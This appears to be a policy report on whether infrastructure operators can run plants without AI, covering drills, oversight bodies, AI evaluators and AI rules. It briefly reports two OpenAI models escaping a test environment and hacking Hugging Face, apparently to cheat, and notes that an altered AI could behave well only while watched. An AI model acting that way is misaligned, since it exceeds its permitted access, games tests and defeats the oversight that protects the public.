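A drill that ends when the column is steady leaves most of the three days untested. Seventy-two hours includes six 12-hour shifts, with handovers and tired staff at four in the morning. Staff also have to schedule repairs without the AI's forecasts and coordinate with neighbouring units. The proposal gives no reason for the 72-hour figure, and no single figure will suit every plant. The owner of a distillation column can shut it down after a few hours if that is cheaper, but a waterworks has to supply water for as long as the AI is unavailable. Parts of the Ukrainian control systems were out of action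 for months, so three days might be too short a test for a company preparing for a cyberattack.

At the end, the AI should return to service in stages. Under the proposal, engineers first find the cause and check the system's data and model. The AI then works out what it would do while people continue to run the column. When the AI and the operators disagree, engineers can look at what happened next to see who was right. If the results are good, the AI goes back to advising, and later to controlling the column. This gives operators some extra practice and the company a fresh comparison between them and the AI. The comparison would be less reassuring after a cyberattack, because an attacker could have altered the AI to behave well while it was being observed.

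### How often to practise

How often operators need a session depends on how fast their success rate falls and how low the company is willing to let it go. Suppose that 95 percent of operators can steady the column in time just after training, and that only 60 percent can after 12 months without practice. Both figures are assumed. If the decline is exponential, so that the rate falls by the same proportion every month, then after t months it is

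success rate = 95% × e^(−kt)

A rate of 60 percent after 12 months gives k = ln(95 ÷ 60) ÷ 12, or about 0.0383. To find when the rate falls to 85 percent, divide again:

t = ln(95 ÷ 85) ÷ 0.0383 ≈ 2.9 months

The interval changes a lot with the standard:

| Lowest acceptable success rate | Longest gap between sessions |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months |
| 85% | 2.9 months |
| 80% | 4.5 months |
| 75% | 6.2 months |

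With a session every three months, the rate would fall to 84.7 percent just before the next one, which is close enough for most purposes.

No company will know its own figures that precisely. If 12 of the 20 operators pass after a year, the pass rate is 60 percent, but with so few operators the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 39 to 78 percent. The longest safe gap for the 85 percent standard would then be between six weeks and nearly seven months. The calculation also assumes that one session brings everyone back to 95 percent, and that diagnosing a fault fades as fast as working the valves, though diagnosis may well fade first, as the pilots showed. A sensible company would start with a session every three months, score each skill separately, and shorten the gap for any skill whose scores fall.

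### What practice costs and what can go wrong

To stay above 85 percent, each of the 20 operators needs five sessions a year. If a session lasts four hours, that takes 400 working hours, roughly a quarter of one person's working year, plus the instructors' time. A large chemical company can spare the time, but it is harder for a small water company with six operators, where sending one to training removes a sixth of them and someone else has to cover the shift. Small companies could share a simulator and an instructor if their plants are similar enough.

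Running without the AI also gives up whatever the AI was saving. The AI at Yokkaichi cut steam use by 40 percent, so running the plant by hand for 72 hours would use about as much steam as five days with the AI. A plant manager will see that expense on the energy bill, but no bill will show the money saved when practice prevents an emergency.

Practising on live equipment can also cause the accident it is meant to prepare people for. In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could keep the cooling pumps running during a power cut. Staff had disabled some of the safety systems, and a delay of about ten hours left the test to a night crew who hadn't prepared for it. The reactor exploded, and its dangerous design was a major cause. Few plants could fail so badly, but crews elsewhere could make the same mistakes. A crew that practises without AI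 on a real plant should leave the shutdown system on, and should cancel the drill if it has to run late with different people.

A company can use assumed figures to check whether live drills are worth the risk. Suppose the AI fails seriously once in ten years, and practice cuts the crew's chance of mishandling the failure from 40 to 15 percent. Practice then lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 2.5 percentage points. If the five crews hold a total of 20 live drills a year, and each drill has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing an equally bad accident, the drills add 1 percentage point of risk a year and are worth holding. If each drill's chance is 1 in 500, they add 4 points and do more harm than good.

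Simulators avoid this danger, but operators who practise on one learn its behaviour, which may differ from the plant's. If the simulator shows the column settling in ten minutes and the real one takes thirty, a crew may think its correction has failed and make another. American reactor rules address this by requiring repeated tests of the simulator against the plant, and other industries could do the same. Some AI controllers, including the one at Yokkaichi, are also trained on a simulator before they control the plant. If operators practise on the same simulator, its errors will cause them and the AI to make mistakes in the same conditions. They would do better to practise on a separate simulator, or at least on recordings of real upsets that the AI's designers didn't use.

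Most sessions should therefore be on a simulator, with an occasional live one on a quiet day, when the shutdown system is on and the crew can easily hand control back to the AI. Live sessions are still worthwhile because a simulator won't reveal that a valve nobody has turned by hand for three years is stuck, or that the only person who knows the password for the manual controls is on holiday.

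## Independent bodies that check the experts

A company that designs its own drill, sets the targets and grades the results can easily make its crews look ready. A regulator can check the drill, but it may also have approved the AI system, as the FAA approved the 737 MAX. It helps to add an outside reviewer who understands the work and gains nothing from a particular result, like the goldsmiths who test the Royal Mint's coins.

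An independent body needs its own specialists, whose careers don't depend on pleasing the people they judge. It needs funding that those people can't cut off, and a legal right to see the data. It needs facilities, such as a laboratory or a simulator, to run its own tests. It must also be free to publish, because a company can easily ignore a warning that nobody else reads.

A formally independent body can still lack the time and staff to check experts' work itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, a presidential commission found that only one body independent of the nuclear regulator's staff regularly reviewed safety questions. Its members worked part-time and had few staff, so they relied on the regulator's own employees to follow up their concerns.

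### Crash investigators who make no rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aircraft accident in the United States and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress moved it out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so it could criticise the department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration. According to PolicyRisk's *National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*, the president appoints its five members for five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may come from one party.

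Investigators can enter a crash site and demand records, and they examine flight recorders and broken parts in the board's own laboratories. Manufacturers, airlines and unions lend engineers to the investigation, but the board alone determines the cause. Under the U.S. Code's *CHAPTER 11*, a majority of members may discuss business in private only if they take no vote and, where possible, both political parties are represented.

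In March 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed at Colorado Springs, and the National Transportation Safety Board couldn't find out why. In September 1994 another 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in much the same way, killing 132 people. Boeing argued that a pilot had probably pushed the wrong pedal. Investigators chilled the valve that controlled the rudder, fed hot fluid into it, and found that it could jam. A Boeing engineer reviewing the results then noticed that a jammed valve could send the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's command. In 1999 the board named this the most likely cause, and the FAA later ordered a redesign for the whole fleet. The board could hardly have understood the valve without Boeing's help, but Boeing had less reason to keep looking for a mechanical fault once it blamed the pilots.

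The board can't make anyone follow its recommendations. It began calling for systems that automatically stop a train before a collision around 1970. Congress didn't require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A body with the power to give orders might have got the systems installed sooner, but it would have had to defend its own orders whenever it investigated a later crash.

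Board members' jobs are less secure than the law suggests. By law, the president can dismiss a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the White House removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without saying why. Brown has challenged his removal in court. *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'* (Funk, 2026) reports that the White House fired another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, citing reports of misconduct that he denies. WTOP (2026) reports that this left two members from each party and a vacancy for the president to fill. Members who can lose their jobs without explanation have a reason to avoid offending the White House, though neither case proves that anyone wanted to change a finding.

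The NTSB is also short of money and staff. NTSB (2025) asked for $145 million and 445 full-time posts for the 2026 financial year. Retirements, other departures and a hiring freeze had cut the staff from 445 to 416 by September 2025, according to NTSB's *FY2027 Budget Submission*, and USAFacts counted 406 in May 2026. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had told Congress that it needed between 485 and 500 people, according to Revill's *DOGE Team Begins Reviewing NTSB*. At the time, it had 427 employees and 1,250 open investigations, or about three investigations per employee.

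### Two laboratories that review each other

Nuclear weapon designs are so secret that hardly anyone outside the laboratories can judge them. The United States opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, nine years after Los Alamos, and each became the other's best-informed critic. Teams from the two laboratories formally competed to design weapons during the Cold War, and nuclear tests were the final check on their designs, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Since the United States stopped testing in 1992, the laboratories have had to rely much more on expert review, both within and between them.

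The two laboratories separately studied how long a warhead's plutonium core lasts, using old plutonium and samples altered to age faster. Plutonium slowly damages its own crystal structure as it decays, and planners had assumed a life of roughly 45 to 60 years. In 2006, after an outside group of scientists called JASON had reviewed the work, the government announced that most cores would last at least 85 years. The result is easier to believe because Los Alamos makes the cores, and a shorter life would have strengthened the case for a large new factory.

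The two laboratories can still miss the same errors. The University of California managed both for decades and still helps run them, and both fit their computer models to data from the same past tests. The second laboratory may therefore be a less independent check than it seems.

The reviewers also need to do design work of their own. *Committee* (Tabirian, 2016) reports a finding that the state of design competition was inadequate to maintain design and production skills.

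A water regulator could not afford two complete laboratories, but it could copy the arrangement on a small scale. Two teams could test the same AI controller with separate simulators and write down their conclusions before comparing them. The regulator could then investigate the points where they disagree.

### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening but recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators hadn't heard about the earlier case and made a similar mistake.

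The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within the year, partly to pass on such warnings. It also sends a team of about twenty people, some borrowed from other plants, to inspect each plant for about two weeks every two years. It grades each plant but can't close one. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

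*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book based on more than a hundred interviews, found the nuclear industry's self-regulation surprisingly successful. The companies cooperated because, after Three Mile Island, an accident at one plant could ruin them all, hence the book's title. In 1987 the regulator, the NRC, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had already criticised the plant repeatedly, but its problems had not been fixed. After the shutdown, INPO sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left.

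Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one per reactor a year by the late 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC had also tightened its rules and the plants' owners had gained experience. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, called the NRC pro-industry and counted "high priority" safety issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had taken years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed it.

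INPO's reports are confidential, which encourages plant staff to admit mistakes but leaves the public unable to check the grades. A campaign group sued to see reports that INPO had given the NRC, and lost in 1992. The companies that INPO inspects also fund it, so it depends on them. The arrangement probably works only because the companies fear that the NRC will step in if INPO fails.

Peer inspection would suit water companies and grid operators better than AI developers. In 1979 most American power companies had local monopolies and lost nothing by helping one another, and the same is true of most water companies today. AI developers compete for the same customers. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's released models in 2025 and published the results, but neither could demand a test that the other didn't want.

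### Congress's lost technology office

Legislators also need somebody to check what experts tell them. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972. Near its end, according to AIP, a federation of physics societies, OTA had 190 employees, a budget of $21.97 million and a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. It did studies that committees requested and gave the finished reports to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*, so no committee chairman could suppress a report he disliked.

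The OTA produced about 750 reports, including a 1989 study of electric power grids listed in the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*. In 1988 it warned that the software for President Reagan's planned missile shield might fail catastrophically the first time anyone needed it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* credits a study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million. It also credits the office with saving at least $60 billion by raising doubts about a federal synthetic fuels company. That claim is harder to accept because falling oil prices were undermining the company anyway.

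In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, partly so that it could ask for deeper cuts elsewhere. Closing OTA provided about a ninth of that cut. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, opponents argued that OTA duplicated other bodies and that the congressional auditors, the research service itself or the National Academies could do its work. Some complaints were fair, because OTA's studies often took longer than Congress could wait.

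The balanced board of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) protected it from capture by one party but gave neither party much reason to fight for it. John Gibbons, who had run the office for 14 years, said in a report included in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Some members of both parties did fight for OTA, but they lost. Its legal independence didn't help, because Congress could stop funding it without repealing the law that created it, and did.

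The argument that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work proved partly right, since the Government Accountability Office now does technology assessments. In 2019 a review Congress had commissioned advised strengthening that office and the Congressional Research Service instead of reviving OTA, according to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science savvy Congress refuses to die*. But by then Congress had gone 24 years without a dedicated technology assessment office, during which it had to decide what to do about the internet.

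### The bodies that check AI

The public bodies that test AI are much younger, and none has everything the older cases suggest such a body needs. The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) itself. The American budget comes from an Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and the European figures come from Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

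| Body | Resources | Access to models | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | By agreement with developers | Regular reports |
| CAISSI (US) | $10 million a year | By agreement with developers | Stopped in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | 36 staff in the evaluation unit | Can demand it, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover | Must protect trade secrets |
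| METR (nonprofit) | Donations | By agreement with developers | Developers may redact confidential material |

AISI is the best equipped of the four. It has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of government computing, and HM Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report that AISI's tests of models before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They also point out that it relies on developers' goodwill to get the models.

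That goodwill nearly ran out in September 2026. The White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies", as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). By 11 October the White House had reportedly changed its mind (The Telegraph, cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

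*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the British government has since tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of such powers among the gaps in British regulation. A statute would help if a developer were reluctant to cooperate, but it would help less if the US government told the developer to refuse.

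The American centre has fallen furthest short. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press put its budget at about an eighth of AISI's. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers even that too small. One director lasted a few days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

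Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI to report to it informally. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more money and prominence, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening because the centre stopped publishing its assessments. Congress began asking why in August.

CAISSI does have access to the models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic have been renegotiated and continue. But according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre must also guard American technology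 against burdensome foreign regulation. An official who finds a serious fault in an American model would be giving foreign regulators an argument for regulating it. A House committee has advanced a bill to establish the centre in law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)), though OTA was established in law and still closed.

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a developer to fix a model or take it off the market. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Its evaluation unit has several developers to watch but is smaller than the 47-person FAA office that struggled to oversee Boeing.

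A right to ask is also of little use to officials who don't know what happened. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on the test. A leading member of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned about the incident from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

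METR can't demand evidence from developers, as its review of Anthropic's redacted evidence showed, but no government can dismiss its staff. It complements a public body well but can't replace one, because a developer with something to hide can decline to invite it.

### Where the infrastructure engineers are

AISI lists people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Oxford, GCHQ and the prime minister's office among its leaders and staff. It doesn't mention any power, water or transport engineers, and neither does NIST's description of CAISI, though both bodies may employ a few. Both mainly study cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether AI systems behave as intended. A specialist in these subjects could find that a model ignores a pressure reading without knowing whether that would burst a water main.

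Britain's closest equivalent is a new £70 million centre that will use AI to find cyber weaknesses in critical infrastructure. AISI's Challenge Fund also pays outside researchers. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, a minister mentioned protecting critical infrastructure among the fund's aims. In the United States, CAISI coordinates with the Department of Energy, whose laboratories employ power engineers. One of these laboratories, Argonne, built GridMind.

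Sector regulators already employ engineers who know the plants, and they have legal powers over the utilities. AISI has AI specialists and access to the models. They could form one team for a particular test. The water regulator's engineers would write the cases, such as a worn pump with a drifting vibration sensor, and AISI's staff would run them. The engineers would then decide which wrong answers mattered. Neither group could do this well alone, but together they could do it without learning each other's whole profession.

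The AI specialists should belong to a shared pool. Suppose six regulators hire one specialist each, and each specialist has a 25 percent chance of leaving in any year (both figures are invented). The chance that at least one regulator loses its only specialist within the year is

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%

A pool of six experts shared by regulators would lose one or two people in a typical year and almost never all of them, assuming they leave independently. But an AI company might hire several at once. The pool also needs a rule for which regulator to help first, or the one with the most political influence will get most of the help while a small water inspectorate waits.

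### Hiring from the companies under review

Most people who know how to build the strongest AI models have worked for the few companies that build them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that the EU AI Office must therefore draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. The UK's AI Security Institute has openly recruited from AI companies. Jade Leung, who became its vice-chair in September 2026, used to lead a team at OpenAI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Older bodies also recruit from industry. John DeLeeuw, who joined the US National Transportation Safety Board in March 2026, had managed safety at American Airlines.

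Someone who has run a developer's safety tests knows things that documents don't record, such as which tests the company takes seriously and which questions it would prefer not to answer. An overseer that refused to hire such people would probably have to take more of the companies' claims on trust.

Habit and ambition are a greater danger than bribery. A former employee may share the company's assumptions about which risks are serious, and so fail to test for other risks. An official who hopes to return to a much higher salary in industry has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI pays less than the private sector. Industry experience also goes out of date quickly in AI, so a body that can't study new models itself has to keep recruiting from the companies that can.

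Several ordinary rules would reduce the dependence. New recruits could sell their shares and stay out of decisions about their former employer for a couple of years. Departing officials could wait before joining a company they have assessed. The NRC moves its resident inspectors to another plant after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. Each rule has drawbacks. For example, a long waiting period could put off the best candidates.

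The slower remedy is to train some people from the start of their careers, as Rickover did. A graduate who spends three years testing models at AISI and two with a water regulator would understand both AI models and water regulation, and would have no obligations to a developer. AISI already has the computing power and models for this training, but it would have to stop if developers withdrew their models.

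## What current rules require of infrastructure operators using AI

A water company can give an inspector a better answer about whether it could manage without its AI if the law has already required it to find out. The European Union, Montana and New York have made rules that cover AI in infrastructure, and cybersecurity agencies from seven countries have published joint advice. The rules and advice differ in how much they support the four things an overseer needs: information, competence, authority to stop the AI, and the ability to run the service without it.

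### Which systems the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, including AI meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants aren't on that list, though AI in some of their equipment may count as high-risk under product-safety law. Railway and aircraft equipment has its own safety laws, and the Act's oversight duties don't apply to it directly.

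The definition of a safety component is therefore important. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them.

An amendment in July 2026 narrowed the definition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the supplier determines a system's purpose, and that a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation has no safety function. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that such a system still falls under the definition if its failure would endanger health and safety.

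It is unclear how these rules apply to a tool like TenneT's GridOptions. TenneT could argue that the tool is for optimisation, because it relieves congestion cheaply. A bad plan might overload a line, but an operator checks each plan first. The Act's definition of AI covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The first version of GridOptions may fall outside that definition because it searches through layouts using rules that engineers wrote.

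An AI that sets chlorine doses at a waterworks is more clearly high-risk, since a wrong dose could make people ill. But its supplier could argue that a separate automatic shutoff would prevent that harm. If the authorities accepted that argument, a plant with such a shutoff would be exempt from the oversight duties, even though a shutoff doesn't help anyone run the plant without the AI.

### What the EU asks of overseers and their employers

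Article 14 of the Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people assigned to oversight can understand the system's "relevant capacities and limitations", notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly (European Commission, *Article 14*). The supplier must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The overseers must be able "to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the high-risk AI system", and to stop it so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state".

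The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The company must also follow the supplier's instructions and tell workers' representatives before it introduces the system at work. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the supplier and the authorities and suspend its use.

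A water company that suspends its AI must still supply water, and neither article requires it to have staff who can do so without the AI. Article 15 mentions backup or fail-safe plans, but only as one way to make a system robust. A regulator could argue under Article 26 that nobody really has authority to stop an AI if stopping it would cut off a city's water. That reading seems fair, but no court has tested it because the duties don't apply yet.

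Companies must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. If the AI assesses the condition of pumps, companies should presumably keep its logs for years, since a pump may fail long after the AI rated it as sound.

The duty to report serious incidents has a gap too. The Act's definition includes "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Engineers reversed the Iberian blackout within a day, so a similar one caused by AI might not qualify on that ground. It would still qualify if it led to a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

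### Sixteen more months

These duties would have applied to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). For AI that is high-risk because of product-safety law, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Parliament and Council's main reasons were that technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both late, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. This is a reasonable argument for the parts of the Act that depend on standards, since a supplier can't easily show that its product meets an unfinished standard. It is weaker for Article 26, because a company doesn't need a European standard to decide who may switch the AI off, or to test its operators before they come to rely on it.

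A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A gas company could install an exempt system in 2029, for example. Orrick notes that AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may cover some city-owned waterworks. Suppliers update AI products often, so many products could lose the exemption quickly. But the exemption also gives suppliers a reason to delay improvements that would trigger the new requirements.

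The amendment also weakened a duty that applied to every company using AI, whether or not the AI was high-risk. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop it. Legislators thought the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms. Neither version required anyone to know how to run a plant manually.

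### Montana's shutdown requirement

As introduced in 2025, the bill for Montana's Right to Compute Act would have required companies with AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a risk management policy. The title on the bill's last page still contains both the old and new wording, and reads "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy".

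The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) allows a company to write this policy after it has put the AI in control. The policy must be reasonable and must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the American standards agency NIST. A plan prepared for federal rules is enough. The Act sets no deadline or specific penalty, and companies don't have to send the policy to anyone.

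The Act also applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision." It doesn't define that term, so a company could dispute whether opening a valve counts. NIST's framework recommends having a way to switch AI off, so a conscientious company might still adopt one, but the law requires the company only to consider the framework, not to follow it.

The infrastructure section is a small part of a law whose main purpose is to protect computing from government. State and local authorities may restrict the lawful use of computers only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The Act gives the risk management policy as an example of such an interest, and doesn't mention shutdown or manual operation. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, and few interests are more compelling than keeping the water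 running. Even so, an official who wanted utilities to practise operating without AI might first have to defend the idea in court.

### What New York will learn from its list

New York issued its September 2026 order because, by regulators' own admission, "the actual extent and scope of AI systems" in the state's utilities was unclear, Utility Dive reports. Utilities must list their uses of AI and disclose their policies and procedures for it. They must also state what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International. The commission voted on 17 September, and the first filings were due 60 days later, in mid-November. National Grid said it would provide its inventory.

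The commission defined AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition probably includes a search tool like GridOptions, which might fall outside the European law. A broad definition makes sense for a list, because staff can become as dependent on a search program as on a neural network.

According to Utility Dive, the order requires disclosure but sets no standard for staff competence or manual fallback. The commission could move closer to such a standard by adding two columns to the list: how many employees can do each job without the AI, and when they last did it. Because utilities report twice a year, regulators would see the number fall from, say, twelve to five while there was still time to train more people. Utilities could exaggerate the figures, but an inspector could ask to watch one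 of the counted employees do the job without the AI.

### Advice from the cybersecurity agencies

The most useful account of what a company should do is voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published it in December 2025 with partners including Britain, Canada and Germany. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the "manual skills needed for managing systems during AI failures". They say staff should learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or their own senses, and know what to do when its output is wrong.

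The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a mechanism for returning it to traditional automation or manual control. Companies should set thresholds for switching back to a system without AI, such as a minimum safe level of performance. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Companies should also limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person involved, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

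Some of the advice concerns contracts, since a company has the most bargaining power before it signs. It can insist on being able to disable AI features itself and ask whether the product works without a constant connection to the supplier. The contract should also require the supplier to report signs that its AI can give bad advice. A small utility may not get all this from a large supplier, but it can at least find out which features it could not turn off.

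The guidance doesn't include a drill in which staff run the plant without AI. A company could follow it by installing a changeover switch and writing a procedure, even if its night crew had never used either. The agencies also state that all actions under the guidance are voluntary.

| | Information | Competence | Authority to stop | Running without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Supplier's instructions, monitoring, logs | Trained, competent overseers | Required | No general duty |
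| Montana | No specific duty | No specific duty | Dropped from the bill | Dropped from the bill |
| New York order | List of AI uses, twice a year | Disclosure of policies | Disclosure of policies | Disclosure of policies |
| Joint guidance, voluntary | Inventory and logs | Training in checking the AI | Owner can disable features | Fallback mechanism, no drill |

### Should companies have to prove that fallback works?

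None of the four requires a company to show that it can run its service without AI. Some older rules unrelated to AI come closer, such as the annual operating test for American reactor crews. NERC's standard EOP-008 requires the main grid operators in North America to test each year how they would handle losing their control centre. They must time the move to a backup and run from it for at least two hours. This shows that regulators can require companies to prove they have a working fallback without interrupting service. But the backup centre may use the same AI as the main one, so a grid operator could pass every year without anyone working unaided. A regulator could fix this at modest expense by requiring the AI tools to stay off during some of these tests.

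Having a fallback doesn't seem very controversial. BP and some Australian infrastructure companies contributed to the joint guidance that recommends one. Companies object more strongly to a legal duty to prove that the fallback works.

One argument is that regulators should judge the service and leave the methods to the company. Article 26 of the EU AI Act similarly leaves companies free to organise their own resources for oversight. This approach works for things that show up in the service, such as water quality. It doesn't work for the ability to operate without the AI, because customers who get good service while the AI is running can't tell what would happen without it.

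A company could also object that manual control may be the worst available fallback. If a simpler automatic controller can keep a pumping station running, money for training staff to run it by hand might be better spent on a second controller. This is a good objection to requiring companies to prove they have a *manual* fallback, and the joint guidance accepts traditional automation as an alternative. A law could let the company choose its fallback but require the company to show that it works, including that the staff on shift know how to start it and can tell when it is failing.

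Cost is a more serious problem for small companies. If a yearly exercise cost a hypothetical £60,000, a company with a million customers would pay 6 pence per customer, while one with 5,000 would pay £12. A law could allow small companies to hold joint exercises, or to test less often if a neighbouring company has agreed to send staff.

A duty that applies only to AI might also discourage companies from buying useful systems, or encourage them to call their AI something else. The difficulty of defining a safety component suggests that they could argue over this label too. Legislators could avoid this by basing the duty on what the system does. For instance, it could cover any software whose loss would interrupt the service within a day, whether or not it uses machine learning. This would exempt software that only drafts customer letters and a maintenance planner that staff could do without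 for a month.

Companies could reasonably worry that publishing the results of a failed exercise would show attackers where to strike. The regulator could keep the details confidential and publish only how many companies passed, as long as its own inspectors attended some of the exercises and could order a company to repeat one.
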